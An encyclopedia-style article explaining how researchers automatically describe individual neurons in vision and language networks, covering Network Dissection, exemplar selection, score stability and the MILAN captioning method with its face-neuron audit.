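# Automated description of individual neurons with language and vision-language models

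## Neurons, activations and the first automatic labels

Automated neuron description is a technique in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks. One model writes a short phrase describing what a single neuron in another network responds to, such as "names of sports fields". Researchers usually start from the inputs on which the neuron's output is highest. Since 2022 they have used language models to write the descriptions, as well as vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Network Dissection, the 2017 method on which much of the later work builds, named neurons automatically without a language model.

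### Neurons in image and text networks

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one unit of a layer. For each input, it outputs a number called its activation.

In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a neuron is one channel of a layer. The network slides the neuron's small grid of weights across the image and computes one activation at each position, so each neuron produces a map of activations per image. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examines a network whose last convolutional layer has 256 neurons. Each produces a 13-by-13 map, or 169 activations per image.

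In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, for example, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane", yet neuron 150 of the last convolutional layer activates strongly on airplanes. Bau and colleagues could tell airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) just by checking whether the highest activation in the neuron's map exceeded 23.4.

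Transformers, the design behind current language models, read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. The neurons are the hidden dimensions of the feed-forward part. Let x be the list of numbers that represents the text up to a given token. Neuron i has input weights kᵢ and output weights vᵢ, and, leaving out constant terms,

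activation aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

layer output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here f is a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, an x · kᵢ of 2.1 gives an activation of 2.1, and −0.8 gives 0. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in layer 13 of a 16-layer model that activated most strongly on text that stops partway through a time range, such as opening hours "from 11:00 am to".

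Because f acts on each hidden dimension separately, individual dimensions play a role in the computation that arbitrary mixtures of them do not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for dimensions that the architecture singles out in this way. Being singled out makes a dimension more likely to correspond to something a person could name, but doesn't guarantee it.

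### From labelling by hand to an automated process

A model's outputs may not show how it arrived at them. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gave biased rules of thumb and deception as examples of what could be hard to detect from outputs alone. It proposed studying a model's individual components as a simple first step.

At first, people inspected neurons by hand. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, reported units in an earlier type of text model that tracked line length, quotation marks and brackets. Zhou and colleagues had already developed a routine for inspecting image networks. They showed paid crowd workers the 60 image segments that activated a neuron most, and asked them to name the common theme, mark the segments that did not fit it, and classify the theme as a colour, texture, object and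 so on. For around 60% of the neurons in each layer, more than three quarters of the segments fitted the theme.

For text, Geva and colleagues gave graduate students the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most strongly. The students wrote down every pattern that recurred in at least three of the 25 beginnings. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

The students covered 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is small by current standards, has 307,200. Covering all of them the same way would mean reading 7.68 million snippets, 1,920 times as many as in the original study.

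Automated methods follow the same procedure as manual ones, but without a human reader. Researchers first run a large collection of images or texts, called a probe dataset, through the network. They then pick exemplars, the inputs that will represent the neuron, usually those that activate it most. They generate a description from the exemplars and test it on other inputs, because a description can fit the exemplars but fail to match how the neuron responds elsewhere.

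*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), defines three commonly used names for the models involved. The subject model is the network whose neurons are under study. The explainer writes a description of a neuron. The simulator uses only that description to predict the neuron's activations on given text, and researchers compare the predictions with the true values. In OpenAI's work, GPT-2 XL was the subject model, and GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. Many methods, especially those for images, have no simulator and test their descriptions in other ways.

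*ADAG* (2026) still uses this process. In one of its prompts, the explainer receives a list of excerpts with the activating tokens between double braces, and must say what makes the neuron activate strongly. The prompt includes a warning that a neuron's activation in a language model cannot depend on words that come later in the text.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A short phrase can describe a neuron that responds to one thing, but many neurons respond to several. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To rule out some subtle likeness between cats and cars, they generated images that increase the neuron's activation. These images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

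A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The 3.6 patterns per neuron in the study by Geva and colleagues are weaker evidence of this for text, because one neuron's patterns can be related. For example, one neuron in the study responded to military contexts and to text ending in "base" or "bases". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set a stricter standard, which a varied set of exemplars is not enough to meet. They call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also alters the model's behaviour with respect to each of the concepts.

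The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Olah and colleagues found an apparent case in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

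Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in small artificial networks that had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When all five concepts were regularly present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, with some interference between them. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

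If it does carry over, directions may be better to describe than individual neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons treated as one unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is a direction learned by an auxiliary network, which is trained so that only a few features are active at once.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the naming of neurons in convolutional networks. The method treats each neuron as if it outlined one kind of thing in photographs, and names the neuron after the thing it outlines best.

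The photographs come from Broden, which combines five existing datasets. It has labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels at once, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each neuron, the method collects the activations at every position in every image and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. It then enlarges each activation map to the resolution of the labels. The pixels above the threshold form the neuron's mask.

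The next step compares this mask with the mask of each concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both masks ÷ pixels in at least one of them

The method adds up the intersection and union pixels across the dataset, then divides the first total by the second. IoU ranges from 0, when the two masks never overlap, to 1, when they coincide. The method labels the neuron with the concept that has the highest IoU, and counts the neuron as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

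Suppose the images contain a million pixels, so the neuron's mask has about 5,000. Lamps cover 8,000 pixels, of which 1,000 lie inside the mask, so the IoU for "lamp" is 1,000 ÷ (5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000), or 0.083. Walls cover 200,000 pixels, of which 3,000 lie inside the mask, so the IoU for "wall" is 3,000 ÷ 202,000, or 0.015. The neuron is labelled a lamp detector although three times as much of its mask lies on walls. That seems reasonable, since the mask covers less than 2% of the wall area. But because the mask's size is fixed, very common concepts cannot meet the threshold. Even a mask that lay entirely on walls would score only 5,000 ÷ 200,000, or 0.025.

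The threshold is lenient for rarer concepts. If the mask and the concept each cover 5,000 pixels, an overlap of 385 pixels is enough, so over 92% of the mask can lie on something else. Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. The score is therefore easier to trust for comparing networks than for judging a single neuron. A low IoU also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The airplane neuron in VGG-16 scored 0.09 in a later version of the method, which marks the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. A neuron that marks only part of each airplane can still be good at telling airplanes from everything else.

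In the 2017 paper, raters also saw 15 highlighted image patches per neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only neurons for which people had already agreed on a meaning, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

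Single neurons are far better units to describe than random directions in activation space, even if superposition affects them. Bau and colleagues showed this by rotating the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a random mixture of the old neurons. The rotated layer carried exactly the same information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%.

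*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises these results, pointing out that only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any neuron, and that overlap does not show what the network uses a neuron for. The 2020 study of VGG-16 partly addresses the second objection. When four neurons that matched snow, mountains, houses and trees were set to zero, the network's accuracy at recognising ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, with chance at 50%.

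### Logical combinations and the fixed list

Network Dissection labels each neuron with one concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so their search starts from single concepts, extends the best ones by one concept at a time, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. On the last convolutional layer of the image classifier ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, the best single label for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that joined pitches, courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields reached 0.17, and showed that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and their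 formulas, and judged 69% to have learned some meaningful combination and 31% to be polysemantic.

Both methods can only use concepts that someone has put on the list. Another neuron in ResNet-18 received the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but Broden has no label for those, so a reader who sees only the formula would probably mistake this neuron for a polysemantic one.

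Adding concepts to the list takes a lot of work because people have to outline every instance of a new concept in every image, and few datasets with such outlines exist. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, avoided this work by having a segmentation model outline whatever concepts the user names. For the highest range of activations, formulas built on the model's outlines reached a mean IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for human outlines. For the lowest range, they were slightly worse (0.212 against 0.219). The user still has to think of the concepts beforehand. CLIP-Dissect (2022) also requires a list of concepts but doesn't need pixel labels, while MILAN (2022) uses no list and writes a free-form phrase for the image regions that activate a neuron.

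## Choosing the examples that represent a neuron

On 50,000 texts of 64 tokens each, a single neuron produces 3.2 million activations, more than an explainer can process. The explainer therefore usually receives only the exemplars, and if they are unrepresentative, even a very good explainer will describe the neuron wrongly.

### From activations to exemplars

To choose exemplars, researchers score each image or text in the probe dataset and keep the few with the highest scores. The score is usually the neuron's highest activation anywhere in the input, which favours brief, strong responses over steady, moderate ones. For example, a four-token text with activations of 0, 0, 9 and 0 ranks above one with activations of 3, 3, 3 and 3, although the first has a lower average (2.25 against 3).

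For MILAN, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, define a neuron's exemplars as the set

E = {x : a(x) > η}

where x is a patch of an image, a(x) is the neuron's activation on that patch, and η is a threshold. Taken literally, the set includes every possible patch that exceeds the threshold, so in practice they keep the 15 images that activate the neuron most. They set η at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations and mark the regions of each image that exceed it.

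OpenAI ranked text excerpts to choose examples for each neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it represented each neuron with the top 20 of 50,000 texts. Other accounts put the sample at 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens. With either figure, the top 20 are at most 0.04% of the sample.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model first trained on web text. To cover both chat and web text, they combined a million chatbot conversations with 10 billion tokens from web pages. They placed the model's standard 30-token chat opening before each web excerpt so that the model would process the excerpt as a user's message. They took the exemplars from a third of the data and used the rest for testing.

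Neurons in this model need two sets of exemplars. Each has two lists of input weights, k and k′, and its activation is

a = SiLU(x · k) × (x · k′)

where SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues collected the texts at both extremes. For one neuron, the most negative activations came from texts about the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. The most positive came from texts with phrases like "eastern sierra" and "east coast". A ranking from the top alone would have missed the Pacific Northwest.

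| Method | Probe dataset | Exemplars for each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN on image networks | Images | Top 15 images, with regions above the 99th percentile marked |
| GPT-4 on GPT-2 XL | 50,000 or 60,000 text excerpts (accounts differ) | Top 20 excerpts |
| Transluce on Llama 3.1 8B | A million chats and 10 billion tokens of web text, in excerpts of up to 95 tokens | Separate sets for the most positive and most negative activations; the explainer sees 10 to 20 at a time |

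The length of an excerpt matters too, because an explainer cannot take into account context that the excerpt leaves out. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the units of language models, stores short examples. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the site's examples for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small and found 17-token windows centred on the strongest activation, with eight tokens on either side. If a feature depends on text two sentences earlier, such a window will not contain it.

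### The same neuron in different corpora

A ranking can only include examples from the probe dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters for BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. The "neurons" in this study are the 768 dimensions of a vector that BERT's last layer computes for a whole sentence, not feed-forward neurons. Each neuron has one activation per sentence, so sentences can be ranked without taking a maximum over tokens.

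The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through the same unmodified model. The sentences came from four corpora, which were Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. On the Quora corpus, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or a band's new contract. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had only one of these three corpora would have had good reason to be confident in a description that failed on the other two.

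To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The two annotators knew which corpus each set came from but not which kind of set it was. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 neuron sets (80%) and 4 of 29 random sets (14%). They counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. So the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences, but they often did not carry over to another corpus.

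Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space, and a simple classifier given only the vectors can distinguish most of the corpora. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences that score highest on any one dimension come from the edge of the region, and they often resemble each other because they are neighbours. This closeness would give them a shared topic even if the dimension did not encode it.

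Unusual sentences add to the problem. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. These outliers cannot be the whole cause of the illusion, because it remained after the researchers removed them.

Some dimensions did have a consistent meaning. In a separate test, the researchers divided each corpus into five equal groups by activation and counted 915 common tokens in each group. Within a single corpus, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with about 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but most trends were specific to particular corpora.

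Combining several corpora in one probe dataset may not help if the inputs are then ranked together. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, all ten activations in one corpus exceeded all ten in the other, so a joint top ten would have come entirely from the corpus with the higher activations. Ranking each corpus separately avoids this.

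It is uncertain how strong the illusion is for feed-forward neurons. In BERT, random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did (27 of 33 sets), but in AlexNet, neurons matched far more concepts than random directions did. One possible reason is that BERT's sentence vector does not pass through a non-linear function dimension by dimension, so the architecture does less to distinguish its dimensions from other directions. The advice to try several corpora still applies to any kind of unit, because the top-ranked examples always depend on the inputs.

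### What the strongest activations leave out

Even within one corpus, weaker activations may follow a different pattern from stronger ones. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations that texts on each of several known topics produced. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they studied dimensions of the vectors that pass between layers. Each topic's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and in the neurons most relevant to a topic, the distributions had different centres.

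Neuron 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B, for example, is mainly associated with science and technology news. Texts near the middle of its distribution were about chips and microprocessors. Those near the upper end mixed technology with business, as in a report on flat-rate pricing for Wi-Fi hotspots. Those near the lower end were about genetically altered marathon racers and soldiers voting by e-mail. An explainer that saw only the upper end could easily describe this as a neuron for telecoms companies and leave out the chips. The researchers show just three texts for each level, so the example mainly serves as an illustration.

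Their intervention is better evidence. For each topic, they took the range

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ is the neuron's mean activation for the topic and σ the standard deviation. They then tried to make the model fail on one topic, either by setting whole neurons to zero or by setting them to zero only when the activation fell within the topic's range. They did this to half of the neurons in a late layer of GPT-2, which was sorting articles into 14 categories. Accuracy on the target category fell by about the same amount either way (81 points for whole neurons, 78 for ranges). Accuracy on the other categories fell by 15.4 points with whole neurons and only 1.5 with ranges. Different levels of activation therefore carried partly separate information.

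The separation was much less clean in Llama. On news articles, both interventions lowered accuracy on the target topic by about 93 points, but the range-based one also lowered accuracy on the other topics by 48 points, compared with 66 when intervening on whole neurons. The ranges for different topics must overlap considerably. Feed-forward neurons may also behave differently, because many of them are inactive on most text.

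One way to account for weaker activations is to show them to the explainer. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this in 2024 with SAE features in GPT-2. It compared descriptions written from the top 10, 20 or 40 examples with descriptions written from samples of the top 200, samples of all the examples, and a mixture. Descriptions written from only the top examples were narrow and scored lower, while those written from the whole range worked better on weakly activating text.

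The test favoured this outcome to some extent. EleutherAI drew its activating test examples evenly from ten bands of activation, so giving the explainer examples from the whole range made them similar to the test examples. EleutherAI acknowledged that this match should raise scores. Later work by members of the same group found that sampling from every band can also make descriptions too broad.

There is a good case for using the most strongly activating examples. Atkinson and Feucht note that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from highly activating texts than from random ones. Neurons tend to activate rarely, so a random text often contains nothing to describe. This is compatible with EleutherAI's result, which concerns sampling across a feature's activation range rather than sampling text at random. Weak activations can also mislead, since EleutherAI found them less related to what a feature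 seemed to represent and harder to score.

The choice depends partly on what the description is for. Top examples are useful for finding what activates a neuron most strongly, but they are a poor guide to what the neuron contributes to ordinary text, where its activation is usually lower. Choi and colleagues used top examples because earlier work had found them informative, but they sometimes saw model behaviour that depended on activations well below the top. OpenAI claimed only that its best-scoring descriptions accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

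### How far the choice moves the scores

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how stable scores are when the examples change. They used SAE features, not neurons, in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. In one experiment, they generated and scored new descriptions on four corpora: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs had been trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and computer code. Each sample had 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens. In another, they kept to the Pile and made five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activated each feature most.

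Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score under all conditions. An ICC near 0 means that a feature's scores differ across conditions about as much as scores differ between features, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. The study treats anything under 0.5 as poor. The table gives the ICC for the simulation score, which is the correlation between simulated and true activations, and for the detection score, which tests whether a model can use the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature.

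| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Draw of examples | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Draw of examples | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Wording of the description | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Wording of the description | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Paraphrasing a description hardly mattered, but changing the corpus or the examples drawn from it did. In the study's detailed results for simulation scores on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 50% of the variance (the main text gives 59%), the corpus for 38%, and the design of the SAE for only 2%.

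A low ICC between corpora is sometimes expected, since a feature for programming syntax should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both general text, and their top ten features by simulation score overlapped less than chance would predict. The corpus also determines which features can be described. Of the Pythia features, 258 activated at least once in the Pile sample and 215 in the Wikipedia sample. Only 143 had ten activating texts in the Pile, so samples this small may exaggerate the instability.

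The results for the draws are harder to interpret because the mean simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Independent draws for more than 200 features should give nearly equal means, so something probably shifted the scores of whole runs at once. Such a shift would lower the ICC. But it would not reorder the features, so it does not explain why the top ten overlapped no more than chance from one draw to the next.

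Scores can also vary when the descriptions barely change. For feature 2208, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the differences to the texts used for scoring. They recommend repeating the process with several draws before comparing scores, and reporting the corpus, the number of exemplars and the selection method.

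## MILAN: captions for the image regions that activate a neuron

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) treats neuron description as a captioning task. It takes a neuron's 15 exemplar images, each with a mask that marks the most active region, and writes a free-form phrase. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives the example of a neuron in a scene classifier that activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Network Dissection has no label for this combination, and the formula "grass AND animal" would also fail because it selects pixels that show both at once.

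### From image regions to 50 candidates

A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who saw the exemplars E would write the description d. Ordinary captioning models describe one whole image, but this one has to describe what 15 image regions have in common. Hernandez and colleagues therefore adapted an existing model, Show, Attend and Tell:

1. A pretrained image classifier processes each image. MILAN takes outputs from five stages of the classifier, because early stages carry detail such as colours and edges, while later ones carry information about objects and scenes.
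2. The mask weights these outputs so that the most active region counts most. Adding them up across the image gives one list of numbers per image.
3. A recurrent network, which produces text one word at a time, writes the description. Before each word, it recalculates how much weight to give each of the 15 lists.

MILAN uses beam search because always taking the most probable next word can lead to a poor phrase. At each step, it adds one word to every phrase it has kept, then keeps the 50 most probable results. After at most 15 steps, the remaining 50 phrases are the candidates.

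### Favouring specific descriptions

The most probable candidate description may be accurate but vague. In MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, Hernandez pointed out that "dog" would fit many neurons in an image classifier without distinguishing them. One might respond only to the left side of German shepherds' ears.

MILAN therefore also estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron at all. This estimate comes from a second model, which learns from the text of human descriptions and receives no images. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the two probabilities:

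pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Subtracting log p(d) penalises phrases that people use for many neurons. In practice, the full penalty made the descriptions less fluent, because it also discouraged common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues reduced it with a weight λ, which they set to 0.2:

score = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Suppose the candidates include "objects", with p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.08, and "grass near animals", with p(d | E) = 0.06 and p(d) = 0.0005. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

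"objects": −2.303 + 0.505 ≈ −1.80

"grass near animals": −2.813 + 1.520 ≈ −1.29

MILAN chooses "grass near animals" because the exemplars make that phrase 120 times as probable as it is in general, but make "objects" only 1.25 times as probable. A plain captioning model would have chosen "objects".

The full penalty could also favour a phrase that hardly fits the exemplars. Under unweighted PMI, a phrase with p(d | E) = 0.0001 and p(d) = 0.0000001 would score 6.91, higher than the 4.79 for "grass near animals", despite being 600 times less probable given the exemplars. With λ at 0.2, a phrase ten times rarer than another can be at most 1.6 times less probable given the exemplars and still score higher. Beam search is a second safeguard, since such an improbable phrase would be unlikely to reach the final 50.

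It also limits how specific the descriptions can get, because MILAN cannot choose a phrase that the captioning model did not propose. On test neurons, MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, while the human descriptions averaged 4.5 words and used about 4,600.

### The human descriptions

Both models need examples of how people describe sets of image regions. Hernandez and colleagues found no suitable dataset, so they collected one, called MILANNOTATIONS, from seven vision networks:

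| Network | What it does | Training images | Neurons described |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifies images | ImageNet (mostly objects) | 1,152 |
| AlexNet | Classifies images | Places365 (scenes) | 1,376 |
| ResNet-152 | Classifies images | ImageNet | 3,904 |
| ResNet-152 | Classifies images | Places365 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | Generates images | ImageNet | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | Generates images | Places365 | 4,992 |
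| DINO, a vision transformer | Learns to represent images without labels | ImageNet | 1,200 |

These add up to 20,272 neurons, although the project's web page gives 17,000. Three crowd workers described each neuron, producing about 60,000 descriptions. They saw the 15 masked images and had to summarise everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence. They were told that the regions might show several different things, which allowed for polysemantic neurons. The workers earned 8 cents per description, or about $4,900 in total.

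The three descriptions of a neuron often differ. For one neuron in ResNet-152, the workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three could be reasonable summaries of the same pictures, but they would lead to different predictions about whether the neuron would respond to a new image of a garden hose.

### Agreement with human descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, a measure of similarity between two texts, to compare MILAN's descriptions with human ones. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues designed it to recognise paraphrases (*BERTScore*, 2019). When the reference text is "people like foreign cars", measures that count shared words can score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

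BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context. It matches every word to the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, once from each side. The final score, F1, combines the two averages. Because even unrelated sentences get high raw scores, Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

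Here b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. A rescaled score of 0 means two texts are no more similar than a random pair, and 1 means they match perfectly. The MILAN scores are evidently rescaled, since raw scores for such phrases are around 0.85.

In the main comparison, MILAN learned from six of the networks and described the neurons of the seventh. "Plain captioning" is MILAN without the p(d) term.

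| Network described | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Plain captioning | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The p(d) term raised agreement on all four networks, but by only 0.01 on the last. The near-zero scores of Compositional Explanations are weak evidence that its formulas were wrong, because people do not write in formulas and this version had a smaller vocabulary than Network Dissection. Network Dissection was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers left textures out of its vocabulary.

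Other tests measured how well MILAN transfers to networks that differ from those it learned from:

| Learned from | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of one network's neurons | The other 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
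| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

MILAN scored lowest when it learned from an image generator and described classifiers, but that score is still higher than Network Dissection's average of about 0.23 on the same classifiers. MILAN also transferred to the feed-forward neurons of a transformer after learning only from convolutional networks.

Small differences between these scores may not mean much. In *MAMI*, Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024) retrained MILAN with their own data split and somewhat different settings. They got 0.40 instead of the published 0.47 for AlexNet on Places365, and 0.31 instead of 0.28 for ResNet-152.

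### What the agreement scores can show

MILAN's scores look low, but human descriptions of the same neuron agreed with each other even less, with an average BERTScore of 0.17 to 0.27 depending on the network. MILAN could score higher without describing neurons better than people do, because a typical, fairly general phrase can be closer to three different human descriptions than they are to one another.

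Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found an extreme case of this. They selected 103 neurons in ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar, and compared several methods' descriptions with the human ones. The single label "depictions", applied to every neuron, scored higher than MILAN's descriptions in all four groups of layers, on BERTScore and two other similarity measures. The raw BERTScore was 0.854 for "depictions" and 0.847 for MILAN. They concluded that MILANNOTATIONS is too noisy to serve as a standard for comparing methods.

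The noise may also explain why better captioning models have brought so little improvement. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeViL*, used MILANNOTATIONS to train two captioning models that include pretrained language models. Across the 13 tests within and between networks, these models had average BERTScores of 0.381 and 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN.

The scores are therefore good evidence that MILAN learned something about how people describe these images and can apply this to networks it was not trained on, but poor evidence that any one description is right. Because the people and MILAN work from the same 15 images, even perfect agreement would not show that a description fits the neuron's response to other images. Hernandez and colleagues call these tests a sanity check and argue that the real test is whether the descriptions are useful.

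### Which kinds of neuron matter most

They first used MILAN to measure how much different kinds of neuron contribute to a classifier. They had MILAN describe the neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then ranked the neurons by seven properties of their descriptions: the numbers of nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions, the length, the grammatical complexity, and the greatest difference in meaning between any two words. For each property, they removed neurons from the top of the ranking, 2% at a time, and measured the network's accuracy. They compared the results with those from removing neurons in five random orders.

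Accuracy fell faster than in the random orders when the researchers started by ablating neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions. These neurons tend to respond to attributes, such as colour, or to spatial relations. Accuracy fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "animals" and "vehicles".

It is unclear how much of this difference is due to the kind of neuron. Neurons described with adjectives were most common in early layers, and neurons whose descriptions contained very different words were most common in late layers. Removing neurons from an early layer affects everything after it, so the layer alone could account for some of the difference. Comparing neurons within each layer would have been more informative.

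Hernandez and colleagues also suggested that neurons whose descriptions contain very different words make a network easier to fool. They pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, and the network classified the result as "amphibian". They interpreted this as a confusion between vehicles and animals, based on a neuron that responds to both. However, the ImageNet class "amphibian" consists of amphibious vehicles, so the example is weak evidence.

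### Face neurons in networks trained on blurred faces

The second application was an audit of networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) had reported 562,626 faces in 17% of the dataset's images. Blurring them lowered classification accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, but this result doesn't show what the networks still learn about faces.

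Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe neurons in 12 networks trained on the blurred images, and the same neurons in networks trained on the originals. Both sets of exemplars came from unblurred images. They searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected the matching neurons by hand. They counted 213 face-selective neurons in the networks trained on the originals and 142 in those trained on blurred faces, a third fewer. Some of the 142 appeared to respond more strongly to faces of a particular gender or ethnicity.

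This is a good use of automatic descriptions, because the keyword search left people with fewer neurons to inspect, and they could catch wrong descriptions as they did so. The search would still miss any face neurons that MILAN described without the keywords, so both counts may be too low.

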